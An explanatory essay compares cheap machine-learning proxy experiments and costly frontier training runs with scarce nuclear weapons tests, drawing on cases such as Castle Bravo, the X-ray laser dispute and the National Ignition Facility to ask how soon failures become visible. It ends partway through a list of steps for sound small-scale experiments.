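# Fast Experiments in Machine Learning and Scarce Nuclear Tests: How Each Shows Whether a Programme Works

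## The question, and what each kind of experiment costs

A government that pays for a large technical programme needs to know whether the programme works. In nuclear weapons work, the decisive experiment was a full-scale explosion, and the countries that developed the bomb late carried out a handful of these tests at most. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) run many small, cheap trials, use the results to predict how a large model will behave, and then train that model for months on tens of thousands of chips. Both kinds of programme spend heavily before they have a finished product, so the people paying have to judge progress from earlier experiments.

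The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued that political meddling ruined many nuclear weapons projects. Would an AI programme run the same way fail more visibly? Fast experiments might expose the problem early, because a bad idea can give disappointing results within days, and thousands of trials would produce many such results. But the model that the leaders have promised comes out of one enormous run. If only that run can show whether the programme has delivered, then the programme, like the later bomb builders, must wait a long time between rare and expensive tests. How early a failure shows depends on whether results from small trials carry over to the large run, and on whether anyone with authority hears about them.

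Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, because AI development spans tens of firms and countries, private companies lead it, and no hard line separates peaceful systems from dangerous ones. Those differences matter a great deal for stopping the technology from spreading, but less for what an experiment costs and how soon it can prove a plan wrong. The paper also reports that firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. Because there is little evidence from state-run AI programmes, most of the cases of state management have to come from nuclear history.

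### The experiments themselves

An explosive nuclear test is a detonation that produces nuclear yield, the energy of the explosion, measured in kilotons or megatons of TNT. Brookings' *Nuclear testing at the Nevada Test Site* describes how the United States tested devices underground. Crews drilled a shaft 3 to 12 feet wide and 600 to 5,000 feet deep, lowered the device in a long canister full of instruments, ran miles of cable to recording stations on the surface and filled in the hole. The cables carried the measurements out, but the explosion destroyed the device and everything else in the shaft, so nobody could examine the device again.

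Weapons laboratories also run subcritical experiments, in which no self-sustaining chain reaction takes place. These produce no nuclear yield, and the American moratorium on testing does not forbid them. They are probably the closest nuclear equivalent of AI's small trials, but they are not quick. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) counts 34 since 1992, about one a year. Officials hope to run three a year by the end of the decade.

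The AI models discussed here are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time until the function fits a body of data. Carrying out this process once from start to finish is a training run, and the final training run produces the model a company releases. Compute is the amount of calculation a run uses. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in money. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the final run of OpenAI's GPT-4o used between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

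Loss is the usual measure of how training is going. A language model reads text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gave the word that really came next a probability p, its penalty at that point is −ln p, and the loss is the average penalty over all N points:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30. Lower is better, and even small differences can be meaningful because the loss is averaged over a lot of text.

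Before a run starts, engineers also have to choose its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the model's internal numbers. A bad choice can waste the run, so researchers first run proxy experiments, which are small, cheap training runs used to predict the results of a large one. To test a new idea, they train two small models that differ only in that idea and compare their losses. A fitted formula called a scaling law then helps them extrapolate the result to larger models.

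Compute therefore limits how many ideas a laboratory can try. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that there is nothing worth running on the compute without researchers. He uses a model by the analyst Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, doubling compute with the same staff speeds up progress by about 37 percent. Tadepalli treats the equation as one option among several, so the exact exponents deserve little weight.

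### Counting nuclear tests

The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States counts 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. That is about 22 a year, or one every 16 or 17 days. Each test took far longer than that to prepare, but the laboratories prepared many at once, and a surprising result in one could soon influence another. American weapons scientists therefore did not wait years between tests, as is often imagined.

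It fits smaller programmes better. China conducted 45 tests, according to Michigan Public's *Trump says he wants to resume nuclear testing*, an NPR report from October 2025. That is about 1.4 a year between its first test in 1964 and its last acknowledged one in 1996. (Washington alleges that China also conducted a covert test in June 2020. Beijing calls the charge entirely unfounded, as the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên reports in *Mỹ thử nghiệm nổ ngầm dưới lòng đất với mục đích gì?*) Later programmes tested even less. India, Pakistan and North Korea have each carried out about six detonations, depending on how one counts devices fired together. South Africa built weapons without any acknowledged test, and Iraq and Libya never got as far as testing.

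So the scarcity of tests limited newcomers most, and from the 1990s it limited nearly everyone. The United States has observed a testing moratorium since 1992, and officially aims to be able to test again within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. In October 2025, President Trump called for a return to testing. Defense Daily reports in *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* that Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, has since defended the preparations.

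How long a nuclear test takes depends heavily on how much people want to learn from it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* cites a 2011 Energy Department report to Congress, which estimated that a small test for political reasons would take only 6 to 10 months. Corey Hinderstein, a former deputy head of the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, told NPR that a basic demonstration would take about 18 months and that a test with scientifically useful data would likely take years. A 2003 study by Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, found that planning for some experiments had to begin up to 5.5 years before the explosion and that some work continued for up to two years after it.

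The Congressional Research Service cites a 2012 National Academies study which found that complying with environmental, health and safety rules affected the timetable for a nuclear test more than technical needs did. A president can waive those rules in an emergency and test fairly soon, but would give up most of the data.

### The $140 million test

People in this debate often put the cost of a nuclear test at about $140 million. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, gave NPR that figure as a "ballpark" based on estimates he had seen. The Federation of American Scientists gives a range of $132 million to $146 million, citing the 2003 Sandia study. It reports that the study found an underground test would cost $76 million to $84 million in dollars of the time.

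According to its abstract, *An estimate of Sandia resources for underground nuclear weapons effects testing* covers only what Sandia would need to field its own experiments again. Panels of specialists picked five representative experiments and estimated their cost. The $76 million to $84 million covers all five in a single test, including the work of 164 to 174 full-time staff. The study assumed that others would provide everything else the test required, which on any natural reading includes the shaft, the device and the work of the other laboratories. The Federation adjusted this partial cost for inflation and presented it as the cost of a whole test.

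A second problem is that Sandia was costing weapons-effects experiments, which examine what a nuclear explosion does to other equipment. A government that only wanted to show that its bomb goes off would need none of the five. The figure is therefore too low for the kind of effects test Sandia had in mind, and it doesn't estimate the cost of a bare demonstration. The Independent's *Experts warn Trump's nuclear testing revival could cost $100 million* reports experts saying that even a simple test might exceed $100 million, but it is unclear whether that figure is independent of Sandia's. In the planning document that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the government says only that cost and timing would depend on the details of the test. The public evidence supports little more than the estimate that a test would probably cost over $100 million.

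### Where the AI money goes

The headline price of training a large model also covers only part of the cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis (Denain and Wu, 2026), compared three companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on research compute. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and 9.6 percent of it went to the final runs of released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish accounts, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively, each over a one-year period. Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's.

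The numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI built OpenAI's total from press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed two years and so counted $2 billion. The share of final runs would be 12 percent if it had counted $1 billion and 8 percent if it had counted $3 billion, so the conclusion holds either way. MiniMax's share is less certain, because much of it depends on the company's Hailuo video models, and Denain and Wu could only narrow the training cost of one of these to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12 percent, close to the other two, though Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound.

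These figures are also shares of spending, not computation. Chips sit idle more of the time during experiments, between runs or after a failed job, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

Roughly 80 to 90 percent of the research spending went to things other than the final runs. These included small experiments, but also synthetic data (text that models generate for other models to learn from) and models that the companies trained but never released. Each proxy experiment can be cheap, but together they can cost an enormous amount. At the common rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, the Nvidia chip behind many of these models, a two-day trial on 64 chips costs about $6,000. A laboratory can run many such trials before anyone outside notices, and a badly managed one can waste a great deal of money on them without ever failing at anything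 large.

Newer spending figures are consistent with this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. The filing figures it reports do not separate final runs from experiments.

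People often put the cost of the final training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at about $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. Using the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million, so $400 million is a reasonable central estimate. If the three uncertainties are independent, a fair range is roughly $200 million to $750 million.

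Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost a similar amount to train, $490 million. It reaches that figure both from rental prices and from the cost of owning the hardware. The two methods are not fully independent, because both start from the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours, which rests largely on vague public statements by xAI.

| Experiment | How many | Cost of one | Wait |
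|---|---|---|---|
| US explosive test, 1945–1992 | 1,054 (about 22 a year) | No sound whole-test figure | A new test every 16–17 days on average |
| Chinese explosive test, 1964–1996 | 45 (about 1.4 a year) | Not established | A new test every 8–9 months on average |
| Explosive test in a later programme | None to about six in total | Not established | Up to 24 years between tests (India) |
| New US explosive test today | None since 1992 | Probably over $100 million; the usual $132–146 million counts only part of a test | 24–36 months by official goal; 6–10 months for a small political test; years for useful data |
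| Proxy experiment | Thousands; developers rarely publish a count | About $6,000 for 64 chips over two days | Hours to weeks |
| Final training run at the frontier | A few a year per developer | About $390 million (GPT-4.5), $490 million (Grok 4) | 90–165 days (GPT-4.5) |

### When one run costs more than one test

On these figures, a frontier training run probably costs more than a simple nuclear test. The nuclear estimate is too rough to show how much more, and a fully instrumented test might cost as much as a training run.

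High cost makes an experiment hard to repeat. A researcher who doubts a $6,000 result can run the trial again with different random starting values, or run it without the new idea and see what changes. Hardly anyone will do that when a run costs $390 million. If a programme's director credits a successful run to his favourite method, there will be no second run without the method to test his claim.

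Chips and time limited OpenAI more than money did in 2024. A $390 million run took about 8 percent of the year's research compute budget, which would be a painful but survivable loss. Each run takes 90 to 165 days, so one cluster can complete two to four a year if it does nothing else. A programme with a single large cluster would therefore get full-scale results a little more often than China did from its nuclear tests, and far less often than the United States did at its average pace.

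A full-scale training run is less like a nuclear test once it is over, because the trained model remains, whereas a nuclear device is destroyed as it produces its data. Developers can copy the model, question it and test it again later for the price of running it. They can also monitor the loss throughout training and stop the run if something goes wrong. Three full-scale runs a year can therefore produce much more evidence than three explosions, provided that somebody is allowed to examine the models and training records.

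Training runs keep getting more expensive. Epoch AI found earlier that the cost of final runs at the frontier had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would pass $1 billion by 2027. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch's data to July 2026 and finds roughly a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, which is closer to a doubling each year. Budgets at the leading companies have grown faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A new flagship model also doesn't always need a bigger final run. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 used less final-run compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. The richest developers may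 therefore be finding it easier to absorb the cost of a failed run.

A poorer state that is content to trail the frontier could keep its runs small enough to repeat, but if its ruler insists on the largest model in the world, it would have to use most of its chips on a single run. Based on Denain and Wu's percentages, all of MiniMax's final runs in the period they studied cost about $32 million, and Z.ai's about $27 million. At that size a developer can afford to fail and try again. In principle, a follower can also skip some experiments by learning from the leaders. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

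## What rare nuclear tests revealed and what they left hidden

The mathematician Richard Hamming went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, in April 1945 to run its calculating machines. He later recalled that nobody could test a bomb at small scale, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of nuclear material, the critical mass. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, Hamming (1980) still wondered why numbers from such primitive machines had matched the first explosion so well when no small experiment could check them directly.

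Shortly before that explosion, a colleague asked Hamming to check some arithmetic, which turned out to be for the probability that the bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming said the arithmetic was apparently correct, but he couldn't vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen because nobody had been able to run experiments at those energies. The colleague replied that he wanted him to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

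Hamming was right about the complete bomb, but the wartime programme ran many experiments on its parts, and some were decisive. Engineers dropped dummy bombs from aircraft to see how they fell, and others worked on detonators. In 1944, a year before the first nuclear explosion, Los Alamos abandoned a plutonium bomb called Thin Man after laboratory measurements showed that plutonium made in a reactor would not work in it. Such measurements could not show that the replacement design would work, and the doubts about it were serious enough that the programme tested it in New Mexico in July 1945.

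Small experiments could also mislead. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how British and German scientists both mismeasured graphite and wrongly concluded that it would not work in a reactor. The Americans told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never found it and relied on heavy water from a single source, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The measurement was fairly easy, and Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the real failure was that nobody went back to check it.

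Weapons scientists could run inexpensive experiments, but they couldn't test miniature bombs, because half a critical mass doesn't produce half an explosion. Training a small language model, by contrast, involves the same kind of process as training a large one and produces a working, if inferior, model. AI developers therefore have a kind of evidence that bomb designers lacked, though they still have to show that results from small models hold for larger ones.

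### Castle Bravo and the wrong prediction

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives its yield as 15 megatons and the planners' prediction as 6 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons and Ord gives it as 5, so the bomb was 2.5 to 3 times as powerful as predicted.

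According to Ord, the designers assumed part of the fuel would contribute nothing, when it released more energy than the part they were counting on. This is the usual account, but the National Security Archive notes that exactly how and why the scientists miscalculated is still classified. Ord connects the error with the fear about the atmosphere. By 1954 the scientists knew far more about these reactions than they had in 1945 and had spent longer calculating, yet they still got a major calculation wrong. One mistake can't establish how often such calculations fail, but it suggests that the men who reassured themselves in 1945 had less reason for confidence than they thought.

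Bravo was a success as a weapon. It showed that a hydrogen bomb could be made light enough to deliver, and later American designs built on it. A manager who only wanted to know whether the bomb had gone off would have been satisfied. The scientists learned more because they had predicted the yield beforehand and could see how far off they were.

A second Castle test, by contrast, yielded much less than predicted. Livermore, the newer of the two American design laboratories, expected about 1 megaton from its Koon test in early April, with a possible range of 0.33 to 3.5 megatons. The actual yield was 0.11 megatons. Analysts traced the failure to a simple design mistake, and within weeks the laboratory called off its other planned test because that device had the same flaw.

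The public learned about Bravo through its fallout, which spread over inhabited islands and forced the authorities to evacuate 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the Defense Department, put the number of islanders who received too much radiation at about 665. Washington had tried to keep the details secret, but 23 contaminated Japanese fishermen returned to port on 14 March. Their boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, contrary to what the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission claimed. The government blamed a change in the wind. According to the National Security Archive, a much later government report found that the debris fell nearby because of the nature of the explosion itself, on a coral reef.

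Koon, unlike Bravo, did not draw public attention by exposing fishermen to fallout. When the Energy Department released the commander's film of the Castle tests, it cut everything about Koon on security grounds. Those grounds may have been sound, since a failed device can reveal a lot about a design. But anyone who judged the series from the film would see the spectacular tests and miss the one that failed.

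### Britain and India announce success

In 1957 Britain wanted to show that it could build a hydrogen bomb in the megaton range. The first three tests of Operation Grapple, held over the Pacific in May and June, yielded roughly 300, 720 and 200 kilotons. The largest, Orange Herald, seems to have got little or none of its energy from fusion, the reaction that distinguishes a hydrogen bomb from an atomic one. The government nevertheless presented the tests as a success, and newspapers reported that Britain had the H-bomb.

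The scientists had measured the yields and knew the claim was false. They revised the design, and in November 1957 the Grapple X test reached about 1.8 megatons, less than six months after the first disappointing shot. Feedback therefore worked well inside the programme. Historians did not publicly refute the original claim until the 1990s, so the time to refutation, from a public claim to the first public evidence against it, was over 30 years. Britain did have a megaton bomb for all but the first few months of that period.

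It is hard to say how much harm the exaggeration did. Ministers gained time, and the laboratory used it well. But nobody reading a newspaper in June 1957 could have told from the announcement whether the laboratory had any idea how to fix its bomb.

India's case is less clear. On 11 May 1998 it set off three devices together and announced that one was a thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb with a yield of about 45 kilotons. Within months, foreign seismologists estimated from the ground tremors that all three explosions together had yielded roughly 10 to 15 kilotons. Indian officials replied that the site's geology and interference between the simultaneous explosions had made the blasts seem smaller than they were.

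In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated test site preparations for India's defence research organisation, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its intended yield. The leaders of the atomic energy establishment rejected his claim. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, because Santhanam thought India should test again before it accepted a treaty forbidding further tests, and the leaders he contradicted had built the device and vouched for it.

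Outsiders challenged India's claim almost immediately, but it took 11 years for somebody with inside knowledge, Santhanam, to do so in public. His statement made the doubts more credible without settling them, because outsiders still cannot examine all of the measurements and India has not tested since 1998. A dispute like this can go on indefinitely when a design has been tested only once and the records are secret.

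### The X-ray laser

In the early 1980s Livermore was working on an X-ray laser, a proposed weapon that would use the energy of a nuclear explosion to fire intense beams at enemy missiles. It became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Only an underground nuclear test could show whether the central idea worked, and the results were classified.

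The best public record comes from two reviews by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) examines what the physicist Edward Teller told the government about the laser. On 22 December 1983, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that three quantities measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering.

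Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of nuclear design, thought this premature. Within six days he had drafted a letter to Keyworth in which he changed the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement", said that many physics questions remained open and denied that the laser was ready for engineering. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and Woodruff didn't. Batzel told the auditors that Keyworth was a physicist who had been briefed on the programme and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

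The two phrases make different claims about what the test had shown. Livermore used computer models to predict each test result. If the measurement came out close to the prediction, the scientists concluded that they broadly understood the physics and could use the models with some confidence for the next step. If it was further off, they had less reason to. GAO found no agreed figure at which "qualitative" agreement became "quantitative", so the scientists could still argue about which word applied after seeing the result.

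Woodruff's language was not always more cautious than Teller's. In a January 1984 memorandum to Keyworth and other officials, he wrote that two of the three quantities were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, which was if anything a stronger claim than Teller's. He used the weaker phrase for the third and added that nobody could judge the weapon's feasibility without more data. He explained his view to Keyworth in a brief meeting that February.

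A year later, on 28 December 1984, Teller made stronger claims when he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. By then he was mainly promoting Super-Excalibur, a concept for a laser with a much brighter beam than the original design, Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force. Livermore had started experiments on some components but had never tried the concept in a nuclear test.

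Woodruff drafted another letter of correction. He wrote that a weapon close to Teller's description was "not impossible, but very unlikely", and that at current funding the laboratory would not reach even Excalibur's brightness that century. With about $150 million a year, he wrote, it might reach that brightness in the foreseeable future, but a full weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He told GAO that he had no problem with the technical comments, but did not want Woodruff asking Nitze for money outside the normal budget process.

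Woodruff could still speak to officials. In February 1985 he spent about two hours with Nitze and went through Teller's letter in detail, but left nothing in writing. He never put his case to McFarlane. He assumed that Batzel would also object to a letter to McFarlane, and the laser didn't come up when he met two of McFarlane's staff.

The same month, Woodruff circulated a draft inside the laboratory warning that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". He sent the Energy Department a different version, which said that Super-Excalibur was simpler in concept but that its physics might prove more difficult. A week later he presented the new brightness goal to a group of senators, without a date for reaching it. He was unhappy with Teller, but he was also running a programme that needed money.

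### Bad measurements and a late dispute

Some of the numbers were also unreliable. According to GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), the Energy Department explained that the laser pulse was so intense that it interacted with the instrument measuring it. So nobody could be sure that the figure for the beam's total power was correct. Livermore's own scientists raised the problem when they analysed the data, and the laboratory changed some of its equipment.

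In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency. According to GAO's later review, Wood's claims about the laser's energy and efficiency relied on test results that Livermore found to be incorrect that summer. Livermore gave the SDI office a set of results in June and corrected ones in July. Woodruff tried to see Casey to give his own view but could not get a meeting.

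In November 1985 the press reported a "design flaw" in the measuring instruments. GAO's auditors disagreed, but kept their reasons classified. They also found no need to have delayed the most recent test. They interviewed every reviewer and critic named in the newspaper account, and all accepted that the laser had produced a beam. Those interviewed were programme participants or peer reviewers, and they generally supported the programme. The auditors did confirm that past tests had given inaccurate figures for absolute power, and they called the laser a research programme "with many unresolved issues".

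Measurement failures were harder to correct in nuclear testing than they are in machine learning. An AI researcher who finds a fault in the software that records the loss can fix it and score the saved model again the same afternoon. Livermore could reanalyse its old records, but if an instrument had failed to capture something, the scientists needed another nuclear explosion to measure it.

Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985 and filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, in April 1987. The grievance became public that October. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* quoted his complaint that Teller and Wood had given policy makers "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" statements and that Batzel would not let him correct them. He also said the laboratory had demoted him to an entry-level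 analyst's post. A university official called the dispute a valid difference of opinion.

Readers had no measurements with which to judge who was right. Woodruff would not tell the newspaper which technical statements he meant, because they were classified. The group that supplied his letter consisted largely of SDI opponents, and one of its leaders called "technically incorrect" a buzzword for fraud, which was more than Woodruff had written.

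GAO reported in the summer of 1988 and largely declined to take Woodruff's side. It compared Teller's and Wood's statements with those made through the laboratory's official channel, which included Woodruff, and found similar official statements for most of the claims he objected to. As early as 1982, the programme's leader had given a White House panel a target date for Excalibur's brightness. The date slipped by a few years in 1983 but stayed within the period that Teller later gave. These official estimates assumed a level of funding that the programme never received. The auditors found no official date for Super-Excalibur.

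Livermore's scientists also disagreed about whether the disputed statements were accurate. Most of those who gave an opinion thought Super-Excalibur was at least conceivable within a few years, especially with considerable support. An Energy Department inquiry had already concluded that Teller and Wood were optimists who spoke for themselves, and the officials who heard them said they did not feel misled. John Foster, one of the two investigators, was a former director of Livermore, so he may have been well informed, but he was not an outsider.

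GAO's auditors used the official channel as their standard without verifying it, and did not try to determine whether either side's information was correct. So they showed that Teller's optimism was widely shared at Livermore, but not that it was justified. The outcome suggests that it was not, since the programme's budget shrank at the end of the decade and work had stopped by 1992 without a usable weapon.

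### Scarce tests or blocked news?

The dates give some idea of what caused the delays.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Teller's letter to Keyworth, December 1983 | Woodruff's written objection, never sent | 6 days |
| First classified critique, August 1984 (according to the press) | Livermore briefs the SDI office on corrected results, July 1985 | 11 months |
| Corrected results, July 1985 | Press report of measurement problems, November 1985 | 4 months |
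| Teller's claim about a desk-sized laser, December 1984 | Batzel tells a House committee that no data support it, February 1986 | 14 months |
| Woodruff's first unsent letter, December 1983 | Press report that Batzel had held back corrections, October 1987 | 3 years 10 months |

More frequent tests would probably have shortened the second interval, since scientists could have compared instruments sooner. They would have made a bigger difference to Super-Excalibur. That concept had no nuclear test, and Batzel told GAO that no data supported or refuted Teller's claim about the desk-sized laser, so optimists and sceptics could both keep their opinions.

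But Woodruff needed no new test to see that Teller was overstating what earlier tests had shown, and it took him six days to put that in writing. The public did not hear of it for a long time because of classification and because a director preferred to keep disagreements out of writing. Within the government, Keyworth and Nitze heard Woodruff's view in person, but McFarlane and Casey did not. None of the four had a written copy of his correction that they could reread or pass to another expert.

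Slow experiments were therefore only part of the problem. Tests were too scarce to settle whether Super-Excalibur would work, but secrecy and Batzel's choices explain most of the delay in hearing that nobody knew. If a state ran an AI programme in the same way, its researchers could get a clear negative result from a small model within a week, and its ministers could still be reading the old forecast a year later.

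If Batzel had sent every one of Woodruff's letters, officials would have received a more cautious account. But given GAO's finding about the official channel, they would also have kept receiving briefings with an optimistic timetable from Woodruff's own department. Letting the people who had the data speak freely would have helped, but they also wanted the programme to continue, so someone without a stake in the budget still needed to examine the measurements.

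### Weapons science without explosions

After the United States stopped testing in 1992, its laboratories still had to tell the president each year whether the existing weapons would work. They developed a programme called stockpile stewardship to do this. Engineers take weapons apart and inspect them for ageing. Scientists test components, run the subcritical experiments described earlier and feed the results into computer simulations.

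The simulations have improved greatly. ASCI Red, a machine built for this work at Sandia, passed a trillion calculations a second in 1996. El Capitan, Livermore's machine for the same work, performs well over a million times as many. With a faster computer, scientists can include more detail and check whether slightly different assumptions change the answer, but they can still leave something out without knowing it.

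American weapons scientists check their simulations against records from over a thousand past tests. A simulation that cannot reproduce the measurements from a past test has something wrong with it. The scientists mostly study weapons that the laboratories tested before 1992, or modest changes to them. The records help less as a design moves further from the tested ones. A new nuclear state could buy fast computers and still have little test data to check its simulations against.

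The laboratories express their confidence partly through a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For some measure of performance, the margin M is the distance between the value that scientists expect and the value at which the weapon would fail. The uncertainty U is how far off they think the expected value might be. They then calculate

confidence ratio = M / U

Suppose, in invented units, that a component needs a score of at least 100 and the scientists expect 130. The margin is 30. If they could be wrong by 15, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2, which is comfortable. If they could be wrong by 40, the ratio is 0.75 and the component could score below 100, even though the expected score is the same.

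This improves on arguing over whether agreement is "quantitative", because it makes scientists commit to a threshold and an error range. The weak point is U, the uncertainty, which can include only the errors people have thought of. The designers of Castle Bravo could have calculated an acceptable ratio while assuming that part of the fuel was inert. Checking against old tests catches many such mistakes, but only if those tests involved the relevant physics.

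### The National Ignition Facility

The stewardship programme's scientists learned a lesson about extrapolation from its most expensive experiment, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), completed at Livermore in 2009 for about $3.5 billion. NIF aims 192 laser beams at a target containing a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel, which undergoes fusion if the beams squeeze it hard and evenly enough. The goal was ignition, usually defined here as getting more energy from the fusion than the lasers delivered to the target. Ignition would let scientists study some of the conditions inside a nuclear weapon without exploding one.

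Livermore's scientists expected NIF to work because of years of results from smaller lasers, especially Nova, and simulations they had adjusted to fit those results. NIF would deliver tens of times as much energy as Nova. The scientists calculated that this would be enough for ignition, which the laboratory planned to achieve by the end of September 2012.

NIF missed the deadline by a long way. The lasers worked, but the capsules released far less fusion energy than the simulations had predicted. They did not collapse evenly enough, and small features, such as the thin film holding the capsule in place, mattered more than expected. Some of these effects were hard to simulate, and others became a serious problem only under NIF's more extreme conditions.

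The scientists spent the next decade changing the targets and the laser pulses. In August 2021 one shot produced about 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy, far more than any before it but still less than the lasers had put in. When they tried to repeat it, they got at best about half as much. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fusion produced 3.15, a little over 10 years after the original deadline. (The facility drew roughly 300 megajoules from the electricity grid to fire that shot, so this was nowhere near a power station.)

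NIF resembles AI development more than a bomb test does, because its builders extrapolated from a smaller version of the same kind of experiment. Despite good data and excellent computers, they were wrong. Once the machine was running, they could fire it again, usually hundreds of times a year in total. They could not present a shortfall in 2012 as ignition, because they had set a numerical target in advance and published enough for other physicists to see that they had missed it.

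The decade of delay also shows that a failed extrapolation is little help in deciding what to do next. The 2012 results proved the forecast wrong but left open whether ignition was possible at NIF. Many people suspected it wasn't, and a government could reasonably have closed the facility on that evidence. A leader who promises that one more year will fix everything may be a fantasist or may be right, and the way to tell is to ask for intermediate predictions and check them. NIF's scientists could do this with ordinary shots, whereas the X-ray laser's supporters needed nuclear explosions.

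### The call to test again

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant, because the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, runs the test site, and no country except North Korea had acknowledged an explosive nuclear test since 1998. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion would exercise the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion, which the laboratories had already been doing.

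The case for an explosive test depends on what question it would answer. If scientists found a fault in an old weapon that their simulations could not resolve, or wanted to field a design far from anything tested before 1992, they might learn something from an explosion that they could not learn otherwise. The laboratories have not publicly said that they need one. A quick demonstration with few instruments would mostly confirm that a weapon works when everyone already expects it to. It could also benefit China more than the United States. If other countries responded with tests of their own, China, which has far fewer test records, would probably learn more from each new one.

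On 30 September 2026 the United States detonated chemical explosives in an underground tunnel in Nevada, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Scientists also released tracer substances and recorded the effects with seismometers and other sensors. They wanted to get better at detecting "decoupled" nuclear tests, in which a country sets off a device inside a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Washington says China's alleged test of June 2020 was decoupled.

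No public report of an American explosive nuclear test had appeared by early October 2026, nearly a year after Trump's order. This is expected given the official preparation time, and it suggests that the moratorium still holds. It is weaker evidence that no very small explosions have taken place. According to NNSA, a large chamber can make an explosion look much smaller to sensors, and the agency is still running experiments to learn how to recognise explosions hidden this way.

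## Judging whether small machine learning experiments are sound

Small training runs are much easier to repeat than nuclear tests. But careless runs take even less work than careful ones, and a team that does hundreds of them can collect many encouraging results that show very little.

Most of these experiments ask what would happen if developers changed one part of a training recipe, which covers the model's design, its data and its hyperparameters. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change as

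effect = average outcome with the change − average outcome without it

The averages are over repeated runs, because two runs of the same recipe never come out quite the same. Frontier models are too expensive for that, so developers use proxy experiments. A careful team goes about it roughly as follows:

1. Choose one change to test, and write down beforehand what would count as success.
2. Train small models with and without the change, keeping everything else the same, including the compute.
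3. Tune the hyperparameters of both versions equally hard.
4. Repeat both with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting values and the order in which it sees its data.
5. Score the models on something that small models can do well or badly.
6. Repeat the comparison at two or three sizes.

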